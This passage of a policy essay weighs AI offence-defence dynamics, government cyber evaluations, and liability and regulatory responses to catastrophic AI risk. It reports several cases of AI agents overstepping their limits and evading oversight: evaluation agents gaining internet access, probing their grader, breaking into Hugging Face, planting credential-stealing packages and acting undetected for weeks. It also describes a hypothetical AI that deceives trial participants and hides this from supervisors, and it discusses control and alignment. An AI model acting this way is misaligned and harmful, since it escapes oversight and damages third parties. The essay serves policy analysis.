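Their main example of a capability that helped defenders is software that finds flaws in other software. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and records which ones make it crash. For years, such tools have found flaws on a scale that no human team could match, and anyone can download them free. Attackers could use them too, but defenders benefited more, because a company has better access to its own systems than an outsider does and can run the tools before it releases a product.

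Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was less orderly than this. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government action might have reduced the damage. They don't expect the arrival of AI to be smooth either. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies often have weak defences. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of these networks and to reward experts who report flaws in them, as technology companies already do for their own products.

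The comparison with fuzzers is weak because a fuzzer only finds flaws, and an attacker still needs the skill to turn a flaw into a break-in. An AI agent that can carry out the whole attack removes that need. Defending still takes longer than attacking, because someone has to write a repair, test it and install it on every machine, and a hospital may not be able to switch off its equipment while this happens.

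### The case against restricting access

Governments could instead try to prevent harm by limiting who can obtain powerful AI, a policy called nonproliferation. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, because the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the best models within months.

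Strict enforcement would have to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Governments might then need to license each new release, control what researchers publish, and perhaps restrict where they work. The rules would have to become stricter as training became cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would keep these powers permanently and extend them to the next technology. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. But people have sometimes accepted such powers. Kapoor and Narayanan note that bombings after the invention of dynamite led to more FBI surveillance.

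They also object that nonproliferation relies on a single barrier. If someone steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one, a country that has relied on restriction may have few other defences. Confining AI to a few companies would also make more products depend on the same models, which raises the risk that a single fault causes many products to fail at once.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience has a political weakness. The executive branch can restrict a handful of AI companies alone, but resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and software firms to work together for years, and the American federal government has a poor record at this. It is easier to show that resilience would work if governments paid for it than to show that they will pay. Kapoor and Narayanan do not reject every restriction. They think testing models before release could give defenders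 time to prepare, and they regard American export controls on chips as a modest step that does little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

### Capabilities that surprise their makers

Thompson admires the original essay but does not think AI's dangers are normal. According to the May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argues that AI models develop capabilities even their makers do not know about, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including bans on selling some products.

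Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, where they point out that cars and social media also had effects on society that nobody predicted. The surprises from chatbots include harm to the mental health of users they flatter, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people predicted has not materialised. But these examples concern what people do with a technology, and Thompson worries about what the technology can do. A carmaker knows a car's top speed before selling it, whereas an AI developer may learn of a model's ability only by testing for it, or after customers find it.

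Backups, spare hospital capacity and practice in emergency response help against many kinds of harm, including harms nobody foresaw. A defence against a particular attack is harder to prepare before anyone knows the attack is possible.

Events in 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to concede part of Thompson's point. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly models could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now consider it plausible that AI agents will upset the balance between offence and defence in cybersecurity.

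### A dispute over adoption and control

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, disputes even the claim about slow adoption. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one survey found that 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

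Surveys like these count people who use AI only occasionally, so AI use may still take up a small share of working hours. The group replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, because an official could get a tariff policy from a single chatbot session. It also thinks the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few obstacles to using their own models, and could use them to build better ones.

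The two sides also disagree about control, meaning monitoring and restricting what an AI system can do. The AI Futures Project accepts that control is useful while systems are close to human ability. For more capable systems, it compares ordinary security to a good password, which keeps out most criminals but not a national intelligence service. An organisation facing an intelligence service also has to make sure its own staff are loyal, and the equivalent for AI is alignment, meaning making systems that act as their developers and users intend. Without alignment, better defensive AI might not help. In the group's scenario, American and Chinese systems built to defend against each other make a deal instead.

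This is a good reason not to rely on control alone if AI becomes far more capable than people. The group expects AI to start improving itself to that point within two to ten years, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of such a rapid change. The argument applies much less to a criminal who uses an existing model.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not call speculative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. The group also points to early 2020, when many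 people thought a pandemic too speculative to prepare for because few cases had appeared outside China. This uncertainty is a reason to gather evidence, but waiting for that evidence before preparing may not be safe.

The disagreement affects policy because some measures help with one danger and worsen the other. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that spreading powerful models widely would strengthen ordinary defences but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading them would even help governments respond to ordinary threats. After a terrorist attack, for example, a government can freeze money more easily in a few large banks than in thousands of cryptocurrencies.

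### How the balance can shift as both sides invest

Better tools may help attackers at one stage and defenders at another. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when both sides invest more in the same capability, attackers can gain at first, and defenders can gain once the investment is large enough.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side has the same probability p of finding any one of them. If the two sides search independently and the defender fixes everything it finds, the number of flaws that an attacker can use is on average

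100 × p × (1 − p)

If the attacker and the defender each find 10 per cent of the flaws, the attacker has about 9 in every 100 to use. At 50 per cent, the number rises to 25, because the attacker finds many more and the defender still misses half of them. At 90 per cent, it falls back to 9, because the defender has fixed nearly all the flaws.

Finding a flaw is not the same as fixing it, however. If the defender fixes only a share q of the flaws it finds before an attacker can use them, the formula becomes

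100 × p × (1 − qp)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In the last column, better tools help the attacker at every level. The number of usable flaws peaks at p = 1/(2q), so it falls before p reaches 100 per cent only if the defender fixes more than half of the flaws it finds. A large software company that can update its products within days might fix that many, while a small hospital with old equipment might never do so.

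An attacker may need only one flaw. Even if defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding each flaw and repair every one they find, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one usable flaw remains.

The calculation assumes that attackers and defenders search independently. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and whoever searches first has the advantage. A few months of early access could therefore help defenders a great deal if they use the time to fix the flaws they find.

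### What the cyber tests found in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete without help. It measures length by the time a human expert would need, and requires the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies growth of nearly sixfold a year.

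Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted. Both were too capable for the test to measure properly. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

AISI also builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, for models to attack. In one small, undefended range, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a full 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

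AISI had spent five months preparing the new range, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The successes were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. (The Jakarta Post gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to a single fast run.)

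Several features of the test made success easier than it would be in practice. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the range had automated protection but no security staff to respond. The network was small and used no cloud services, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

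Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He said that the tools to protect organisations already exist, but that the urgency of using them is new.

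Nearly all of Haigh's advice concerns resilience, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's policy. A hospital could also have such a model test its network for a few hundred dollars, if it had the staff to fix the flaws the model found. The speed of the change supports Thompson. AISI, whose job is to anticipate such capabilities, was surprised, and an attack that one model never managed became routine for its successors.

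### How long defenders have to prepare

Defenders have the most time to prepare while only a few companies have a capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long this period lasts. Two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that users can easily bypass the safeguards on open models, and that AISI warned that defenders have less time to prepare.

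Another result seems to suggest the opposite. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, performed significantly below the newest frontier models. It still outperformed GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and it helped with attacks without refusing.

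Both findings can be true, because the gap in ability can widen even as the lag shortens. When the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every eight months, an open model eight months behind could complete tasks half as long. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model 5.5 months behind can complete tasks only about 44 per cent as long (1/2^(5.5/4.7)).

The lag matters more to defenders than the gap because it determines when anyone will be able to download a capability that AISI has just reported. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model with similar hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027. This projection is based on a few models and could easily be wrong by several months.

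Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that restrictions provide too little time to be the main defence, because the lag is short. A critic could reply that a few months is also too little time to secure schools and hospitals, so even a short extra delay would be valuable. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that restrictions help mainly when governments use the delay to fix weak systems.

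### How quickly people found the 2026 incidents

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents had gained internet access during a security evaluation and, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, were trying to find out how the test was grading them. ITWeb's *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, without knowing whose agents they were. Dandotia's *When the agent escapes* dates the detection to 16 July, but Hugging Face announced the incident that day and may have detected it sooner. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began, and said so publicly the next day.

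The Australian government took much longer to learn of an incident involving Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. An AI agent accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Slow detection, slow disclosure or both could explain the delay.

These delays can be judged against the speed at which AI improves. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that models can complete grows by about 4 per cent in nine days and by about half in 84 days. More than four years passed between the first known rupture of a Takata airbag and the first recall. If this trend lasted that long, task length would double more than eleven times. By the time such a slow process corrected a model, attackers would have long since switched to newer ones.

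The nine days may also give too favourable a picture. Hugging Face is a technology company that keeps detailed records of activity on its systems, and Dandotia says a log of about 17,000 actions let it reconstruct the attack. OpenAI was slower to notice what its own agents were doing. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, as saying they had operated "undetected for weeks". OpenAI's agents had also attacked a software repository before the Hugging Face break-in, but details emerged only in September.

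AISI had an incident of its own and corrected it fairly quickly. During one of its cyber tests, agents with internet access went outside their task and took action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI reported this in August and paused its riskiest tests. AISI then tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and had resumed most of its testing by 1 October.

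Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support their view that danger from AI will grow gradually enough for people to respond. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and even fairly small harms provoked a fierce reaction. Silicon Prairies draws a similar lesson from the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got out of hand and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. That accident led institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

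Their critics can reply that people hear only about detected incidents. If more capable agents are better at hiding, the known cases will be a shrinking share of the total. Ball worries more that malicious people will deliberately deploy large groups of agents, with help that OpenAI's agents did not have. The Jakarta Post reports that attackers have already used AI against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The time available for correction also depends on what the attacker does. Nine days was soon enough to stop agents looking for information about a test, but it would have been far too late if they had been shutting down a power grid.

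## How the law separates unsafe products from catastrophic risks

A company that expects to pay for the injuries it causes will usually spend to prevent them, as long as prevention costs less. Product liability, the branch of law that covers injuries from defective goods, relies on this incentive, and so do many recalls. A manufacturer worth $10 billion that loses a hundred $1 million lawsuits can pay every claim and still have $9.9 billion to protect. The incentive weakens once the harm costs more than the company owns.

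### Harm that costs more than the company

Lawyers call people or companies "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay the full damages they owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this distorts decisions. Someone with $30,000 who causes an accident costing $100,000 can lose only $30,000, so liability gives him no more reason to prevent it than an accident costing $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

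Suppose that an AI company worth $10 billion plans to release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

It therefore bears one hundredth of the risk it creates. A safety measure that halved the chance of disaster would save society $5 billion on average, but the company only $50 million. If the measure cost $60 million, a company that cared only about money would reject it.

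The type of liability also matters. A company pays for any harm it causes under strict liability, but under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) gives the example of a company with $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose among three safety programmes. The table's last two columns follow from his figures.

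| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Company's expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the basic programme is cheapest for the company, at $60 million including its expected loss, but the comprehensive programme is by far the best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would push the company to take more care, because a company that takes reasonable care pays no damages. On his figures, the company would adopt the advanced programme if courts required it, since that would cost $50 million rather than $60 million, but if they required the comprehensive programme, it would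 do better to choose the basic one and risk being found negligent.

A lawsuit after a disaster can also lead a company to take further risks. If the company expects to go bankrupt, it has little more to lose by taking risks that might earn it enough to survive.

### Proving the cause

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the company was careless and that this carelessness caused the injury. If a developer skipped a safety test, the victim has to show that the test would probably have prevented the harm. This can be hard with an AI model, because even its developer may not know why it behaved as it did.

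Identifying the model used to cause harm is harder still when its weights are open. A developer can keep a record when customers use a model through its own service, but if a criminal downloads the model and runs it privately, the victims may never learn which model he used. Ramakrishnan points out that this can reward developers for choosing the riskier form of release.

Courts have allowed claims before when the cause of harm was hard to trace. Many companies sold the drug DES, and some victims could not identify whose pills had harmed them, so courts let them claim from manufacturers according to market share. Courts also relaxed the rules of proof for cancers caused by asbestos. The difficulty of tracing causes is therefore a weaker objection to liability than the limit on what a company can pay.

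Liability also discourages companies from looking for dangers. An internal test that reveals a serious flaw creates evidence that the company knew about it. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI because outsiders depend heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

After a large enough disaster, there might be no working court in which to sue. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to compensate. Any incentive for companies to prevent such a disaster therefore has to apply before it happens.

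### Charging for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks courts could create this incentive by penalising near misses. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposes punitive damages (payments on top of compensation) when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic.

His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 people, at a cost of $100,000 each, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe:

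0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. The company would then pay for the catastrophe it risked, even though it never happened.

According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. A $2 billion award achieves this only if a limited failure was certain. If the chance was 10 per cent, the award would have to be $20 billion for the company to pay $2 billion on average. A company worth $10 billion could not pay that, so the judgment-proof problem can return in the near-miss case.

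The proposal also faces legal obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and American courts are reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensation. In the drug example, they would be 200 times larger. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) adds that courts' estimates of catastrophic risk would probably be erratic, and that companies might find it safer to invest in lawyers than in safety research.

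Weil replies that any policy for reducing risk depends on some estimate of it, and that a jury knows more after a failure than a regulator did before it. That is true, but one failed drug trial would hardly help a jury distinguish a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe, for which the award would be $2 billion, from a 0.02 per cent chance, for which it would be $200 million.

Near misses may also never happen. If a company thinks its system will either work well or fail catastrophically, it has little reason to fear punitive damages. The company might even prevent the small failures without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil accepts this problem in an online comment, and would therefore base the award on how much the measures that prevent the smaller harm would also help prevent the catastrophe.

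### Making companies insure

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy its model unless it found an affordable policy or raised enough money to cover the risk itself.

Insurance would have to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. For the $10 billion company in the example, a premium covering the full expected harm would be $10 billion, and 99 per cent of it would pay for losses the company could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. If the company reduced the chance of disaster from 1 per cent to 1 in 10,000, the premium would fall to $100 million. Compulsory insurance would give the company a strong reason to make the model safer and to prove that it had done so.

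*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds some support for this in studies of environmental damage. It cites a study by the economist Judson Boomhower of oil and gas companies in Texas, where a new insurance requirement made it harder to escape liability through bankruptcy. Small companies then produced less and did less environmental damage. But insurers have far more experience with leaking wells than with AI disasters. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can see how careful a company is, and to weaken the company's incentive to be careful when they can't.

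Private insurers could not cover the largest losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts their limit at the low tens of billions of dollars. Even $30 billion would cover only 3 per cent of a $1 trillion disaster.

Governments have dealt with this limit before, in the nuclear industry. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear operators to buy insurance and capped their liability. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) recommends a similar system of limited liability and compulsory insurance for AI developers. Weil objects that a cap leaves the public with the risk of the worst disasters. He thinks this may be acceptable for nuclear power, which engineers know how to make safe, but not for AI.

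Trout suggests that the government could cover the risks private insurers cannot and charge developers a fee for each training run. Nuclear operators paid a fee based on a plant's maximum power output, which did not reward careful operation. An AI developer's fee would instead depend on risk estimates from a survey of experts, who would be paid in a way designed to reward honest answers. The government could not compensate anyone after human extinction either, but the fee would give developers an incentive to reduce risk before any disaster or near miss. The fee would still be only as accurate as the experts' estimates.

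Other writers want less liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse if they voluntarily obtain certification from private bodies. Kevin Frazier fears that liability rules that differ from state to state would stifle innovation and burden smaller developers, an argument Weil (2025) answers in *The Case for AI Liability*.

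Even some supporters of liability expect it to play a secondary role. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes that developers should have a legal duty to investigate dangers before anyone is harmed, and that independent bodies should check their work. This approach is stronger for very large harms because it does not depend on what the company can pay afterwards.

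### How Europe defines systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI models, which are trained components, and AI systems, which are the products or services that use them. The rules for systems resemble product-safety law. They depend largely on a system's purpose and are strictest for high-risk uses, such as hiring or controlling the safety of machinery. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and show that they comply, but these duties have not yet taken effect.

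The Act imposes other duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk comes from the most capable models and significantly affects the EU market, either because many people use the model or because the model could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and covers faults in shared components.

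The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators can also designate models below that level. Developers must test these models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's division between systems and models is partly an accident of timing. Legislators first wrote the Act for systems with a particular purpose, then added the section on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They did not rewrite the definition of a "serious incident" to suit models. That definition covers deaths, serious injuries, major disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

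When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they damaged no physical property, so the incident might have fallen outside that definition. The European Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. OpenAI reported the break-in to EU regulators, but not a May 2026 attack in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords.

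### American death and damage thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm must also occur in one of the ways the law lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold.

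SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths is far lower than the 10 million that some researchers use for a global catastrophe. But the deaths must occur in one incident, so the law excludes the usual toll from consumer products, however large.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, one millionth of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster. The law is therefore more likely to prevent catastrophes by giving officials and the public information they can act on than by fining developers.

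LawAI argues that companies have to report too little. They must report the theft of a model, or loss of control over it, only if someone dies or is injured, so a foreign government could steal a model without the company having to report it. The internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in may also have been trained with too little computing power for the law to cover it. As training becomes more efficient, a growing number of dangerous models could fall below the threshold. California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend changes, including a wider definition of reportable incidents.

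New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators originally passed set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 brought the law much closer to California's SB 53. Both laws require developers to disclose how they guard against severe misuse of their models.

### One chatbot under two sets of rules

American courts have begun to treat chatbots as consumer products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a chatbot after her teenage son killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the chatbot was a product for the purposes of product liability, which let those claims continue. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling is unlikely to reach a higher court. Ramakrishnan notes that the law remains unsettled. A Missouri appeals court has treated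 a ride-hailing app as a product. A California court decided that social media platforms were not products, but it let negligence claims against them proceed.

The family of Adam Raine, another teenager who killed himself, alleges in a separate lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o over safety staff's objections. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable precautions.

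Product liability fits some of these claims better than others. Juries often have to decide whether a safer design was available. A developer designs the written instructions for a chatbot's behaviour, so a jury could ask whether different instructions would have been safer. But an automated training process produces most of a model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence more directly addresses claims that are really about a company testing too little or failing to monitor users.

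The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. If technical complexity makes a claim too difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. Only individuals can claim, so if an AI agent attacked a company's network, the company would need to rely on other laws.

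Both kinds of rules can apply to the same model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July 2026, so someone injured by a chatbot based on it might bring a product-liability claim. Agents running Sol also took part in the attack on Hugging Face, along with an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI argues that Sol's release makes it a more natural basis for an EU reporting duty than the internal model. That duty would then extend to information about the internal model.

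An incident involving only the internal model would be harder to fit into either set of rules. The AI Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, although some lawyers read it more broadly, and American product liability covers only products a company has sold or distributed. Negligence law doesn't require a sale or release, so if thieves stole a badly protected model before its release and used it to kill people, victims could still sue the developer for failing to protect it.

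### Models or uses?

One objection to these laws is that governments should regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves, just as electrical safety rules cover wiring and appliances rather than electricity itself. A model can discriminate when it is used to rank job applicants but not when it is used in a video game, so an employment regulator is better placed to prevent that harm than an agency that regulates models by the number of computing operations used to train them.

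*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives some support to this view. It follows AI from chip manufacturers through model developers to the final users, and warns that rules become less precise the earlier in this chain they apply. Restricting a model's offensive abilities may also restrict its useful ones. Ramakrishnan adds that a model's ability to find flaws in code also helps defenders, and that there is no obvious point at which this ability becomes abnormally dangerous.

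But some harms do not come from a single use that the law could regulate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a security test inside OpenAI, so there was no customer and no finished application. Someone who steals a model will ignore rules that require permission to use it. And if a fault in one model appears in thousands of products, it makes little sense for each business to look for it separately when the developer could correct it once.

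Curl and Rozenshtein recommend identifying the harm and the person or company best placed to prevent it before deciding where a rule should apply. The rule would usually apply to employers for discrimination in hiring and to developers for the theft of a model. For a cyberattack, it may apply to the developer, the company that runs the AI agent and the owner of the vulnerable network.

LawAI also suggests attaching California's reporting duty to developers rather than to individual models. A company that builds the most advanced models would then have to report serious incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including unreleased models below the computing threshold. The duty would not apply to a small company that modified a dangerous open-weight model, unless that company also counted as an advanced developer.
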